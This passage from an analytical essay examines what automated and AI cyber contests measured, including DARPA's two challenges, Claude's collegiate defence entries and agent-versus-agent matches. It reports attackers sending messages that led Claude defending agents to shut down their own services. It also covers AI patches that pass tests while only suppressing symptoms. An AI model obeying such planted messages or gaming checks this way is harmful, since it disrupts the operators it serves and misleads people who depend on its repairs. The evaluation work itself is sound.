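- One team planted a fake flaw that looked easy to exploit but was unreachable on the contest's hardware, and several rivals wasted attacks on it.
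- Failed attacks cost nothing, so one machine guessed at the secret data at random when it had no working exploit. It guessed correctly once.
- One team's exploits went into an endless loop after scoring, to use up the victim's processor time and slow its other services.
- In the qualifying event, at least one team that reached the final replaced any instruction that crashed with an order to quit. The service still stopped, but this didn't count as a crash.

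Some of these tricks have counterparts outside contests, where attackers try to exhaust the resources of a victim's machine and defenders set decoys. But putting a back door in a security patch would disqualify a supplier.

DARPA also did not tell teams how it would penalise slow patches, and instead let them learn by practising against a test system. It wanted to discourage gaming, but Price and colleagues admit that this approach created too much ambiguity and led some teams to model the penalties wrongly. A machine could therefore lose points because its makers had misjudged the scoring formula.

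### Mayhem against human teams

The day after the final, Mayhem entered the capture-the-flag contest at DEF CON. LegitBS (2016), which ran the contest, had adapted that year's game to the DECREE format. The game penalised patching and let teams download their rivals' patches. Mayhem came last of 15 with 72,047 points. The 14th team had 73,368 and the winner, PPP, had 113,555. LegitBS (2016) noted that Mayhem had pulled ahead of human teams many times during the game. Brumley, who also mentored PPP, recalls that Mayhem was beating some human teams for two of the three days.

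The gap of less than 2% between Mayhem and the 14th team is hard to interpret. In the machines' own final, idle services earned points, which pushed scores together. If the same was true at DEF CON, a weak team could finish close to a much better one. The format also suited Mayhem, whose makers had spent two years preparing for DECREE, whereas LegitBS called the game a "drastic departure" from earlier ones. The 41,508-point gap between Mayhem and PPP is more informative, because a quirk of the scoring is unlikely to explain a gap that wide.

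Brumley gives one example of the machine doing better than people. A member of PPP suspected that a line of code was vulnerable but couldn't work out how to exploit it. Mayhem, which could keep track of a very complicated program state, produced an exploit in a fraction of a second. Brumley thinks people are better at abstraction, at sensing where to look and at inventing new types of attack.

### Proof of principle, and the sceptical reading

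DARPA did not claim more than this result supports. Before the DEF CON game, its programme manager, Mike Walker, predicted that any finish except last "would be shocking" (DARPA, 2016). He said the machines' own final gave "clear proof of principle that machine-speed, scalable cyber defense is indeed possible". DARPA's *“Mayhem” Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016) also quotes him comparing the final to the Wright brothers' first flight, which was likewise a limited demonstration.

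Individual successes are the best evidence for this reading. One service contained a version of a notorious flaw in the mail program Sendmail, which researchers had recreated to study why automatic tools could not find it. One of the machines found the flaw and proved it. Chris Eagle, an organiser, also reported that in at least five of the 20 exploited services, the machines had found flaws that the organisers had not planted. His message is quoted in *Re* (Auto, 2017), a post to a security mailing list.

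The sceptics include some of the people who built the machines. Davidson accepts that the contest showed fully automated defence to be achievable, but says that the machines missed many vulnerabilities and that human teams beat them easily. fuzyll concluded that the machines had far to go before they made the world safer. Eagle's figures support this view, because most of the flaws were stack overflows, similar to the overlong name typed into too small a space. In Eagle's opinion, only one exploit legitimately corrupted the heap, the memory a program requests as it runs, although the services managed that memory in ways that were new to the machines.

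Both readings are compatible if Walker's claim means only that in 2016 machines could find, exploit and patch flaws in small, unfamiliar programs within minutes and without human help. A few verified successes are enough to support that claim, and neither the ranking nor the inactive entrant's score counts against it. The evidence for "scalable" is weaker, because the machines never faced a large program or an ordinary operating system, and their builders knew that every service had a flaw. "Defense" is doubtful too. Nobody exploited 62 of the 82 services, and without reference exploits the final could not show whether the patches on those services fixed anything. DARPA's later AI Cyber Challenge, as Zhang and colleagues describe, replaced the custom programs with real open-source software written in C and Java.

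## The AI Cyber Challenge of 2023–2025 and what its scores measured

Only correct submissions earned points in the AI Cyber Challenge, so an entrant that did nothing would have scored zero. This avoided the main oddity of the 2016 scoring. But a team's score still depended on whether its system kept running for six days and how freely the team let it guess, as well as how well it found and repaired flaws.

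### Six days on real software

Zhang and colleagues wrote the fullest account of the final. They include staff of Kudu Dynamics, which organised the contest, and members of three finalist teams, including the winner, Team Atlanta.

A semifinal in August 2024 reduced 42 teams to seven. After three unscored practice rounds, the scored round opened on June 26, 2025, and ran for about 143 hours in seven phases. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on commercial language models. Under DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025), the systems could reach only the contest's servers, approved language models and whatever they needed to build the software.

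The 48 scored challenges came from 24 open-source projects, 14 in C and 10 in Java. The smallest project was libexif, a 16,000-line library that reads the data stored with photographs, and the largest was Wireshark, a network analyser with 4.9 million lines. The organisers built on OSS-Fuzz, Google's programme for fuzzing open-source software, which provides harnesses and a standard way of building each project. The challenges contained 63 known flaws. The organisers wrote most of these by hand, imitating past flaws, so that the language models could not rely on memorised ones. A few were real flaws that turned up while the organisers were preparing the challenges.

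In 16 challenges, systems had to find flaws anywhere in a project. In the other 32, they were given a proposed change to the code and had to find flaws that the change had introduced or exposed. *ATLANTIS* reports time limits of 12 hours for a whole project and six for a change. Eight of the changes contained no planted flaw, and the rest were short, between 163 and 1,407 lines. For 30 of the 63 flaws, then, the change indicated roughly where to look, as it does in an ordinary code review.

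A flaw counted only if an input sent through one of the supplied harnesses could cause a crash, so the contest gives no evidence about flaws in code that no harness reaches.

### Points for speed, accuracy and pairing

DARPA set the following values. Every value except the bundle's own bonus fell steadily to half by the deadline.

| Submission | Points if immediate | Points at the deadline |
|---|---|---|
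| Proof of vulnerability | 2 | 1 |
| Patch | 6 | 3 |
| Judging whether another tool's report is right | 1 | 0.5 |
| Bundle linking findings about the same flaw | up to 7 | up to 5 |

A bundle was worth half the combined value of its proof and patch, plus up to three points if it also included a matching report from another tool. A wrongly paired bundle lost as many points as a correct one would have gained.

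If a system in a 12-hour challenge proves a flaw after three hours and patches it after six, it earns 1.75 points for the proof, 4.5 for the patch and 3.125 for the bundle, a total of 9.375. A system that only proved the flaw would earn 1.75. The total score therefore mainly measured repair, and the points for proofs, taken separately, are better evidence about attack.

The organisers then multiplied the total for each challenge by an accuracy factor:

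accuracy factor = 1 − (1 − r)⁴

Here r is the share of a team's counted submissions in that challenge that were accurate. The penalty is small until accuracy becomes very low. A team loses about 0.01% of its points at 90% accuracy, 6% at 50%, 13% at 40% and 41% at 20%.

A team didn't lose accuracy for submitting the same flaw many times with different crashing inputs. Patches that failed the software's functional tests didn't count against accuracy either, since programmers often revise a patch after such a failure. But extra patches for the same flaw did count as inaccurate.

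A patch earned points only if it stopped every crashing input that the organisers or any team had produced for the flaw. This was a stricter test than stopping a single input, but it made a patch's score depend on what rival teams produced. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals*, a preview by the company that came second, describes how the company's system looked for crashing inputs that might break other teams' patches.

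### The headline rates

The contest's programme manager, Carney, gave the first figures for the final in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, including a total of 70 planted flaws. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) later corrected this total to 63. The numbers of flaws found and patched stayed the same, so both success rates rose.

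| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, as first announced | Final, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 70 | 63 |
| Found | 22 (37%) | 54 (77%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (61%) | 43 (68%) |
| Patched, as a share of those found | 68% | 80% | 80% |

The correction's only explanation is that the administrator had reviewed the matter. The correction isn't suspicious in itself, because under the rules the organisers were always going to settle the list of flaws after the round, using both the teams' submissions and their own tests. But nine percentage points is a large change to a headline figure that people had already begun to quote.

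The corrected announcement contains another mistake. It gives the share patched as 68% "of the vulnerabilities identified", up from 25% in the semifinal, but both percentages are shares of all planted flaws. Of the flaws that systems found, the share they patched rose from 68% in the semifinal to 80% in the final, so most of the improvement was in finding flaws.

It is hard to say how much of that improvement came from better systems, because almost everything else changed too. The contest's website, AIxCC, lists the semifinal's five projects as the Linux kernel, Jenkins, Nginx, SQLite3 and Apache Tika. Only Tika was used again in the final. In the semifinal, a system could score for a patch only if it had first proved the flaw itself, which held back systems that were good at repair but bad at discovery. The final dropped this requirement, gave teams their own cloud accounts and budgets,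 and let them practise on similar challenges. The language models were also a year newer.

The organisers deliberately made some of the final's flaws easy to find. According to their notes, the flaws in the Wireshark, systemd and shadowsocks challenges, 21 of the 63 in total, were mostly there to test patching and the recognition of duplicates. Easier flaws would raise the discovery rate even if the systems had not improved. Rerunning one semifinal system on the final's challenges would have helped to separate the two explanations. Even so, the rise from 37% to 86% is so large that at least some of it very likely came from better systems.

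The 86% is also the combined result of seven systems, and a customer would normally run only one. Zhang and colleagues list each team's submissions and accuracy, which imply that Team Atlanta proved 43 different flaws. Some of those were real flaws the organisers had not planted, so the best single system found at most 68% of the planted ones.

### What a $152 task was

DARPA put the average cost per competition task at about $152 and compared it with bug bounties, which companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws and which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. The comparison is valid only if a task is roughly equivalent to a reported flaw.

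Carney defines the $152 figure as the cost per "task success", which can be a proof, a patch, a judgement on a report or a bundle, so one flaw could produce four successes. Even this definition doesn't explain the figure. The seven teams spent $359,000 in all, which at $152 each would mean about 2,360 successes. According to the tables by Zhang and colleagues, the teams made only 590 submissions, excluding duplicates, and about 430 of them were correct.

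The most likely explanation is that DARPA counted duplicates. Lacrosse, one of the finalists, crashed early in the round, and its output was almost entirely proofs of the same flaw, more than 1,200 of them. If DARPA counted each one as a success, this malfunctioning system supplied about half of the successes and roughly halved the average cost. Neither the slides nor the announcement gives the underlying count, so this is a guess.

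| What the $359,000 is divided by | Number | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| "Task successes" | about 2,360 (implied) | $152 |
| Correct submissions without duplicates | about 430 | about $830 |
| Different planted flaws found | 54 | about $6,600 |
| Different planted flaws patched | 43 | about $8,300 |

The figures in the last two rows are closer to what a bounty pays for, but they overstate the cost of running one system because the total includes seven systems that found many of the same flaws. Team Atlanta spent about $103,000, or $2,400 for each flaw it proved. Theori, which came third, spent about $32,000, or just over $900 per flaw. Both per-flaw figures include the real flaws and count the whole cost of patching as a cost of discovery. In points per dollar, Theori came first, Trail of Bits second and Team Atlanta third.

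These are also only the running costs. They leave out two years of the teams' work, the $100,000 of cloud computing that DARPA allowed each team for development, and the time organisers spent checking patches by hand. A comparison with a bounty would also need to include the cost of preparing harnesses for software that has none.

About three quarters of the $359,000 went on cloud computing, and $82,000 went on language models. No team used up either budget, so a shortage of money probably did not hold the scores down. Smaller users, however, may struggle with the cost. *ATLANTIS*, the winning system, cost about $720 an hour to run in the final. *OSS-CRS* (2026), which describes software for running the finalists' systems outside the contest, warns that a system without spending controls can cost more than $1,000 an hour.

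### How far basic methods would have got

Zhang and colleagues tested how many of the 63 flaws ordinary methods could find or repair under laboratory conditions, to provide a baseline for the finalists' results.

For discovery, they used plain parallel fuzzing with no language model. They ran the fuzzer three times on each harness that led to a known flaw, using 16 processor cores for up to six hours each time. It found 34 of the 63 flaws (30 of 40 in C and 4 of 23 in Java). The Java programs needed inputs with more meaningful structure, such as valid XML, and many of their flaws made the program hang or run out of memory, which fuzzers handle poorly.

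To test repair, two simple agents received the triggering input and crash report for each of 63 flaws. MultiRetrieval, a minimal component of Team Atlanta's system that searched the code and proposed patches, correctly patched 31. Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose programming agent, correctly patched 33. These counts exclude patches that passed the automatic tests but that experts judged to be wrong. MultiRetrieval ran on a language model whose training data ended before the challenges existed. Model fees for all 63 flaws were $222 for MultiRetrieval and $120 for Claude Code, so an attempt at repair costs a few dollars once somebody has found the flaw and isolated the input that triggers it.

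Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system which reliably applied these basic methods would have finished in the top three. The scoring formula allows a rough check. If the system proves 34 flaws and makes each submission a quarter of the way through the time allowed, the proofs are worth 59.5 points, and each flaw it also patches and bundles adds 8.75. It would have to patch and bundle 18 of the 34 to pass Theori's 210.7 points and take third place. The simple agents patched about half of all the flaws, which would be about 17 of the 34. The system would therefore finish very close to Theori if the flaws that fuzzing finds are only as easy to patch as the rest. They are probably easier, because the flaws that Zhang and colleagues single out as never patched by anyone were all in Java, where fuzzing found very little.

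"Reliably" is also a large assumption. The researchers fuzzed only harnesses that they knew led to flaws, while a contestant had to divide its effort among 301 harnesses, build every project, recognise duplicates and match patches to proofs, all without help. Several expert teams failed at these tasks despite having two years to prepare. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the flaws were often easy to find than that a good score was easy to achieve.

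Six of the seven finalist systems found flaws that the fuzzer missed, so basic methods do not explain all of their results. Each of the six found between 7 and 16 such flaws, and together they found 22. Some of these flaws needed strictly formatted input that fuzzers rarely produce, such as a PDF with an embedded form. A language model can read the source code, work out the format and write a short Python script that produces a valid input.

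There is fairly good evidence that the language models were responsible for this. Three of the teams added little to ordinary fuzzing except language-model components, and all three found several flaws that fuzzing alone had missed. Two other teams used directed fuzzing, an older technique that steers the fuzzer towards chosen parts of the code, but in the challenges based on a code change, this technique found nothing that other teams' systems didn't. Nobody has yet rerun the finalists' systems without their language models, which would settle the matter. Fuzzing might also have found more flaws with more time or better starting inputs.

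Fifteen of the 22 flaws were in challenges based on a code change, where the system had a strong hint about where to look. The result is therefore better evidence for using such systems to check new code than for using them to search a large existing program. Seven flaws were found by neither the fuzzer nor any finalist. Some of these required the system to carry out several steps of encryption or encoding without a mistake.

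The scores for judging other tools' reports also need a baseline. The organisers sent out 13 reports, eight right and five wrong, so a program that marked every report as right would have scored 8. The two best totals were 10, by the team 42-b3yond-6ug, and 9, by Shellphish, the group behind Mechanical Phish in 2016. With so few reports, neither total is convincing evidence of skill.

### Staying up while rivals stopped

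The next table gives the final scores and spending, along with the number of flaws proved and the number of patches that scored. These two counts are calculated from the submission counts and accuracy rates that Zhang and colleagues report. Both cover real flaws as well as planted ones, and one patch can repair several flaws.

| Team | Score | Flaws proved | Scoring patches | Points lost to inaccuracy | Spending |
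|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 43 | 31 | 0.4 | $103,300 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 28 | 19 | 0.6 | $39,600 |
| Theori | 210.7 | 34 | 20 | 16.3 | $31,800 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 28 | 14 | 13.5 | $75,400 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 28 | 11 | 0.1 | $57,800 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 41 | 3 | 0.3 | $39,800 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 | $7,800 |

Team Atlanta scored almost 80% more than Trail of Bits. Zhang and colleagues judge that stability explains most of the gap between the teams. Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive early on, but Trail of Bits levelled off after the third of the seven phases and Theori after the fourth. Team Atlanta kept scoring throughout and built most of its lead from the third phase onwards.

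A single challenge probably caused both failures. The third phase included a version of Wireshark with 47 harnesses of about 20.9 gigabytes each, nearly a terabyte in total, which could fill a system's disks and crash it. The evidence is circumstantial because teams chose which records to send to the organisers. If this explanation is right, the order of the challenges affected the ranking. The organisers had no particular reason for putting that challenge in the third phase. If it had come in the seventh, Trail of Bits and Theori might have kept scoring for several more phases. The final ran only once, so there is no way to tell how often Team Atlanta would win with the challenges in a different order.

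42-b3yond-6ug's score is the most misleading. Its system proved 41 flaws, only two fewer than Team Atlanta's, but came sixth because a bug in how it submitted patches lost it most of its repair points. If it had produced patches at Team Atlanta's rate, and each had earned as much, it would have had about 163 points for patches instead of 14, enough for second place even with no extra points for bundles. Nobody knows whether its patches were that good. But anyone who used the ranking to choose a tool for finding flaws would have passed over one of the two best.

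Even the winner, Team Atlanta, had failures of this kind. Its system did nothing useful on any of the challenges from Apache POI, a Java library for office documents, and those challenges contained seven of the planted flaws. Shellphish set its language-model budget incorrectly and spent less than $3,000 of the $50,000 available.

Team Atlanta won by proving and patching flaws as well as by keeping its system running. It proved more flaws than anyone else, none of its counted proofs was wrong, and it had the most points for C proofs, patches and bundles. Team Atlanta wrote afterwards that the contest had "demanded extreme engineering reliability alongside novel approaches". Bundle points also widened its lead by rewarding the same proofs and patches a second time. It proved about 1.5 times as many flaws as Trail of Bits and had 1.6 times as many scoring patches, but its score was 1.8 times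 as high.

Whether to discount the outages depends on what the scores are used to decide. The ranking is useful evidence of reliability, which matters to a company that wants to leave a system running unattended. But the finalists were not allowed to restart a program that had filled its disk, and most companies could. The low scores are almost no evidence of what skilled users could do with the technology, because an attacker could restart the program too.

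### The price of guessing

Theori, by contrast, lost second place because of inaccurate submissions. Before penalties, it had about 227 points to Trail of Bits' 220. Its penalties for inaccuracy came to 16.3 points, and it finished 8.7 points behind.

Theori let its system submit patches for suspected flaws that it could not prove. According to Trail of Bits, which relied on interviews with the finalists, Theori had developed a mathematical model for this and allowed up to two speculative patches for every confirmed one. Team Atlanta's system could also submit speculative patches, but the team disabled this feature before the final to avoid penalties.

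Theori's policy was sensible under the scoring formula. If a system has already earned 10.5 points in a challenge from a proof, a patch and a bundle, one wrong patch lowers its accuracy to 75% and its score by 0.04 points. A correct patch adds at least three points, even at the last minute, so a guess raises the expected score if it has more than about a 1% chance of being right. In a challenge where the system has earned nothing, wrong patches lose it nothing. The risk comes from submitting many wrong patches. Ten in the first case would lower accuracy to 23% and the score by 3.7 points.

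Theori's losses followed this pattern. Zhang and colleagues trace most of them to bursts of invalid submissions on a few challenges, probably because the system produced patches in parallel without checking properly for duplicates. Twenty of Theori's 63 counted patches scored. The three teams whose systems could submit patches without a proof (Theori, All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain and Lacrosse) had the lowest rates of accurate patches, between 23% and 33%.

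DARPA wanted the accuracy factor to discourage brute force and to reflect the nuisance that bad submissions cause for software maintainers. It discouraged brute force only in extreme cases, and hardly reflected the nuisance. About two thirds of Theori's patches were no use, and the penalty removed 7% of its points. Shellphish was much more careful. It waited at least an hour before submitting a patch, and tested each one with five minutes of further fuzzing. All 11 of its counted patches scored, but they earned 54 points, compared with 102 for Theori's patches. A maintainer who had to read all 63 of Theori's patches to find the 20 good ones might well have ranked Shellphish above Theori.

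## Whether defensive scores show real defence

The AI Cyber Challenge awarded three times as many points for a patch as for a proof of vulnerability, but a patch is much harder to check. Judges can check a proof just by running it. A correct patch must stop every possible input from triggering the flaw and keep legitimate inputs working as before, and tests can only sample those inputs. Live defence is even harder to score, since a network can survive simply because nobody competent attacked it.

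### Wrong patches that passed every test

Zhang and colleagues measured how much automatic tests miss, using the patches that Claude Code and MultiRetrieval wrote for the 63 planted flaws. The tests checked that the patched program could be built, no longer crashed on the known input and passed its functional tests. Two reviewers then independently judged the patches that passed.

| Agent | Flaws with a patch that passed every test | Flaws with a patch that reviewers accepted | Share of passes that were wrong |
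|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (general) | 53 of 63 | 33 of 63 | 20 of 53 (37.7%) |
| MultiRetrieval (specialised) | 57 of 63 | 31 of 63 | 26 of 57 (45.6%) |

Both agents' patches passed the automatic tests for between 84% and 90% of the flaws, but really repaired about half. MultiRetrieval scored higher on the tests, although the reviewers rated Claude Code slightly higher. Both agents ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, so the error rates are out of date as a measure of AI, but they are still a good measure of the tests, which resemble the ones many benchmarks rely on. Reviewing the patches by hand took two person-weeks, which may be why so few evaluators do it.

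The reviewers found several kinds of error:

- Some patches suppressed the symptom. Where a flaw made a program loop forever, agents often put a fixed limit on the number of repetitions instead of correcting the fault that kept the loop going.
- Other patches were incomplete. One hardened an XML reader against documents that trick it into opening other files, but left out a critical security setting.
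- A third group changed what the program does. In a library that unpacks archives, a patch rewrote relative links between files as absolute ones, when it only needed to check that the links didn't lead outside the destination folder. Absolute links break when someone moves the folder, and the functional tests didn't cover this.

The finalists' patch accuracy ranged from 23.3% for All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain to 100% for Shellphish. Theori had 31.7%, Trail of Bits 79.2% and Team Atlanta 83.8%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of the systems made semantic errors less often than the two simple agents, but the figures aren't really comparable. Under the contest's accuracy rules, Theori's low rate partly reflects duplicates, and no team's rate includes patches that failed the functional tests.

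Shellphish's 100% patch accuracy is based on only 11 patches. A system whose patches are right 80% of the time would get all 11 right about 9% of the time. Zhang and colleagues attribute the result partly to the team's strict filtering and partly to the challenges it patched, and they decline to conclude that the team had solved the problem of wrong patches. Any team can raise its accuracy by submitting only the patches it is surest of, so accuracy means little without the number of flaws repaired. Team Atlanta got six patches wrong, but it got nearly three times as many right as Shellphish did.

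### A stricter test of repairs

*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed example of a suppressed symptom from mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language. When a call has 15 or more arguments, mruby's compiler should pack them into a list. A wrong number in the compiler left the arguments unpacked in certain calls with 15 arguments. The part of mruby that runs the program then treated the first argument as the list and read memory it should not have.

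The developers corrected the number in the compiler. An AI agent instead added a check where the crash happened to confirm that the first argument was a list. That stopped the reported crash, but a similar operation elsewhere in mruby still caused one. Worse, if the first argument happened to be a list, the program continued with the wrong arguments and produced a wrong answer without warning. A judge that tested only the original crashing input would have passed this patch.

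To see how common this is, Shen and colleagues assembled 213 repair tasks from C and C++ projects. They chose flaws whose proper fix lay outside the functions named in the crash report, and altered the surrounding code so that an agent couldn't just copy a published patch. They tested 11 agents, including those from the top three teams in the AI Cyber Challenge.

The three best agents stopped the original input from crashing the program in more than 97% of tasks. When the researchers tried other inputs that triggered the same flaw, the pass rates fell to between 75% and 82%. When the patched program also had to behave like a correctly repaired one on legitimate inputs, the rates fell to about half. Across all 11 agents, testing with a single input inflated the success rate by a factor of 1.83 on average. All 11 agents failed the same 67 tasks, and larger budgets didn't help.

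These agents were far more recent than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so better models have not eliminated the problem. But the researchers chose flaws for which a repair at the site of the crash is usually wrong, so the failure rate on ordinary flaws is probably lower. The test may also fail a few good patches that treat an unusual but legitimate input differently from the reference. People make these mistakes too, as Shen and colleagues found when developers' security fixes did not always remove the cause of a flaw. They dropped those cases from the benchmark. Determining whether machines patch worse than people requires the human error rate on the same flaws.

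### Claude in the collegiate defence contests

Patching is only one part of defending a network. The collegiate contests also test whether a team can keep services running and answer business requests while professionals attack its network.

Anthropic entered Claude in two rounds of the western US regional contest in 2025. Claude came 10th of 28 in the eight-hour qualifier in February and sixth of nine in the two-day final in March. The lower relative place doesn't mean that Claude got worse, because the final had a stronger field. Claude also had better tools in the final, because in February the staff had accidentally given it an outdated version of the program it used to run commands.

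Claude faced easier conditions than the human teams in both rounds. In the qualifier, the attackers went after it less aggressively. In the final, it did not have to defend physical devices such as vulnerable security cameras, because its staff could not reproduce the students' setup. The weaker attacks matter more, since the contest is largely supposed to measure how well teams withstand attack. Claude's tenth place in the qualifier is therefore weak evidence of defensive skill, and its sixth place out of nine in the final is somewhat better evidence. Anthropic reports that Claude's services withstood some attacks that did more harm to the human teams.

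Some of Claude's failures would be very odd in a person. One server displayed an animated aquarium to anyone who logged on. The fish pictures filled Claude's working memory, and the system summarised them for a fresh copy of Claude, which forgot that it had been trying to log on. In the qualifier, Claude eventually drifted into philosophical musing and stopped working on the task. An hour-long capture-the-flag task would be unlikely to reveal either problem.

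Anthropic again fielded an all-Claude team in the western regional final in March 2026, and it came fifth of nine. One of the attackers, qweary (2026), describes the event in *Swarnam at WRCCDC Regionals*. The team used 30 to 40 agents, and the organisers excused it from tasks involving a camera, a thermal printer and a control panel. It kept fewer services running than most of the student teams. It may have answered more business requests than all the students combined, but officials rejected over half of its answers as nonsensical, invented or incomplete.

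The attackers also found that they could influence the defending agents by sending them messages. After they sent one suggesting that some of the agents' own services and files were compromised, the agents began shutting their services down. An attacker who can persuade a defender to do this doesn't need an exploit to take its network offline. The message may not have been the only cause, because another attacker had just disabled the team's router. The account also comes from qweary, who had built a rival system of attacking agents and so isn't a neutral witness.

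The best-known result is from the final of the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition in April 2026. The Star's *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, describes ten student teams and an all-AI team from Anthropic that worked with little human help. The AI team came seventh of 11. It had as many as 32 agents, while each student team had eight members. Cost would be a better basis for comparison than headcount, because agents are easy to copy.

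A bigger difficulty is that the teams faced different opponents. According to qweary's *Swarnam at NCCDC Nationals* (2026), the organisers assigned each defending team two to four attackers, who very rarely attacked other teams. The AI team's opponents included two veterans who relied on Claude so heavily that they sometimes went out and left it attacking. The result therefore partly measures how well Claude defends against Claude directed by experts. With different attackers, the AI team could have finished several places higher or lower.

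In April 2026, the AI team finished ahead of four student teams that had qualified through regional contests and behind six others. This suggests that Claude had some useful ability at this work but was not better than the best students. The contests cannot show a trend, because the opponents, tools and models all changed between rounds. In the 2026 regional, Anthropic also gave the student teams money to spend on Claude, so the human side was partly AI.

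### Matches between AI agents

Attack-and-defence matches between agents remove some of these differences, because both sides get the same machines, time and model. *Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) reports 23 such matches on Hack The Box, a training platform. In each 15-minute match, each side had one agent to defend its own machine and another to attack the opponent's identical machine. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.

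The defending agents did significantly better than the attacking agents only when patching a flaw was enough to count as a successful defence. They patched at least one flaw on 25 of the 46 machines in the 23 matches (54.3%), while the attackers gained initial access to 13 (28.3%). Chance would produce a gap this large only about 2% of the time. But the defenders' success rate fell to 23.9% when the researchers also required the machine to stay fully available, and to 15.2% when they further required that nobody had broken in. Neither rate differs significantly from the attackers' 28.3%.

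Balassone and colleagues interpret this as near-parity, which is a stronger conclusion than their data support. For the comparison that requires availability, the 95% confidence interval runs from a 14-point lead for the defenders to a 22-point lead for the attackers. The sample is too small to distinguish equality from a sizeable advantage for either side.

The two rates also measure different kinds of success. A defending agent started with full control of the machine, while an attacking agent started with only the machine's address. The defending agent got credit for repairing one flaw, however many remained. The platform provides no list of each machine's flaws, so nobody can say what share the defenders repaired. People also had to step in when agents struggled with a tool or began changing settings that weren't vulnerable.

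Balassone and colleagues publish the outcome of every match, so readers can check whether patching helped. The next table groups the 46 machines by whether the defending agent patched anything.

| Outcome | Patched (25 machines) | Not patched (21 machines) |
|---|---|---|
| An opponent broke in | 8 (32%) | 5 (24%) |
| Fully available throughout | 11 (44%) | 14 (67%) |
| Fully available and no break-in | 7 (28%) | 11 (52%) |

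The machines that nobody patched did better on every count, so the 54.3% is no evidence that the patches protected anything. More than half of the unpatched machines came through unharmed, mostly because the attackers achieved so little in 15 minutes. Inaction could therefore look like good defence, as it could in 2016, when idle services earned points. The comparison doesn't show that patching is harmful, though. Flaws that were easy for a defender to find were probably easy for an attacker to find too, some break-ins may have come before the patch, and the differences are small enough to be chance.

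机器之心's *网络安全的AlphaGo时刻，或从这466场Agent对局开始* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology press, describes a much larger experiment. In CyberArena, researchers from 2077AI, the University of California and other institutions ran 466 matches among 12 agents, each pairing a model with a scaffold. Each match had three 20-minute rounds. The platform planted new flags every round but left the defenders' patches in place. A third of the score came from capturing flags, a third from protecting them and a third from keeping services working, as measured by checks written for each service's functions.

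This design shows how much a defender can change an attack score. Working alone against undefended targets, with two attempts at each, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.3 all solved the same 30 of the 40 tasks. In matches on those 30 tasks, their capture rates by the third round were 52%, 37% and 35%. Patches don't account for all of this drop, since the agents also had less time and had to defend themselves while attacking. Still, a score of 100% on a fixed set of targets is weak evidence of how well an agent can attack someone who is repairing the software.

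Speed mattered a great deal. GPT-5.6 Sol, which came first overall, took a median of 2.3 minutes to install its first patch, while the others' medians ranged from 3.9 to 12.3 minutes. In one match, Claude Opus 4.8 found the same flaw as GPT-5.6 Sol and two variants of it, but it combined the three repairs and installed them only after 18.9 minutes, long after it had lost its flag. A maintainer might prefer this more thorough repair to the faster one that the match rewarded.

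Even the fast patches often failed to prevent further losses. When GPT-5.6 Sol lost its flag in one round, it lost it again in the next round 44% of the time, compared with an average of 62% for the other entrants.

### Who gains, attackers or defenders

According to *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025), the prevailing view in a survey of AI and security experts was that AI will keep benefiting attackers more than defenders, though the gap should narrow. Balassone and colleagues list the usual arguments for this view. An attacker needs only one working exploit, while a defender has to stop them all. Organisations are slow to install patches. Attackers can also fail and try again, whereas an unreliable defence does damage of its own. They offer their matches as counter-evidence, but the matches are only weak evidence against these arguments, because a defending agent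 could change its machine at once and had to hold out for only 15 minutes.

CyberArena can't settle the question either, because its scores are relative, like chess ratings. If every model became twice as good at both attack and defence, the scores might not change. Models that attacked well also tended to defend well (correlation 0.85). That helps in choosing a model, but it doesn't show whether attackers or defenders benefit when everyone has a better one.

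To find out which side gains from AI, researchers would have to vary each side's access to it separately. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers break into 30% of networks when neither side has AI, 50% when only the attackers have it, 20% when only the defenders have it and 35% when both do. A contest in which all the attackers had AI would show that AI defence works, because it cuts break-ins from 50% to 35%. But defenders would still be worse off than when neither side had AI. None of the contests and experiments described here measured all four combinations. The 2026 western regional came closest on the attacking side, where four of eight student attackers used qweary's agents and four did not. But qweary, who invented the agents, reported only an impression that they made an immense difference and gave no scores for the two groups.

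Such an experiment should measure the share of networks that stay both secure and working, since counts of patches or detected attacks can rise without making anyone safer. Comparing the results with those of an unassisted team and an inactive defender would show how much the AI contributed. The score should also include cost, because a defence that needs 32 agents around the clock may not be worth buying.

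The attackers must also be good, and free to adapt. *The MAL Simulator* (2026) trained programs to defend simulated networks and found that the defenders' losses rose significantly when the attackers had been trained too. Conditions inside the network matter too. *ARENA* (Barbieri, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) compared two defence programs that detected attacks equally well until the format of the security logs changed, and then their results diverged. A company whose logs differ from the contest's can't assume it would get the same level of protection.

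Finally, a defensive score has to include the time needed to put a repair into service. In CyberArena, an agent could rewrite a service and restart it without asking anyone. Shen and colleagues cite an estimate from Google's Project Zero that software vendors took an average of 52 days to fix a reported flaw in 2021. If most of that time goes on review, testing and release, an agent that writes the patch in two minutes will not shorten the wait much, and checking for wrong patches could lengthen it.

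## AI entrants against human teams

An AI developer can enter an agent in a task-by-task capture-the-flag contest alongside hundreds or thousands of human teams and get a rank. People often quote the rank as a percentage, such as "top 5%". That percentage depends on who else played and which tasks the organisers set. It can also depend on how the organisers broke ties and how many copies of the agent ran at once.

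### Two contests in March 2025

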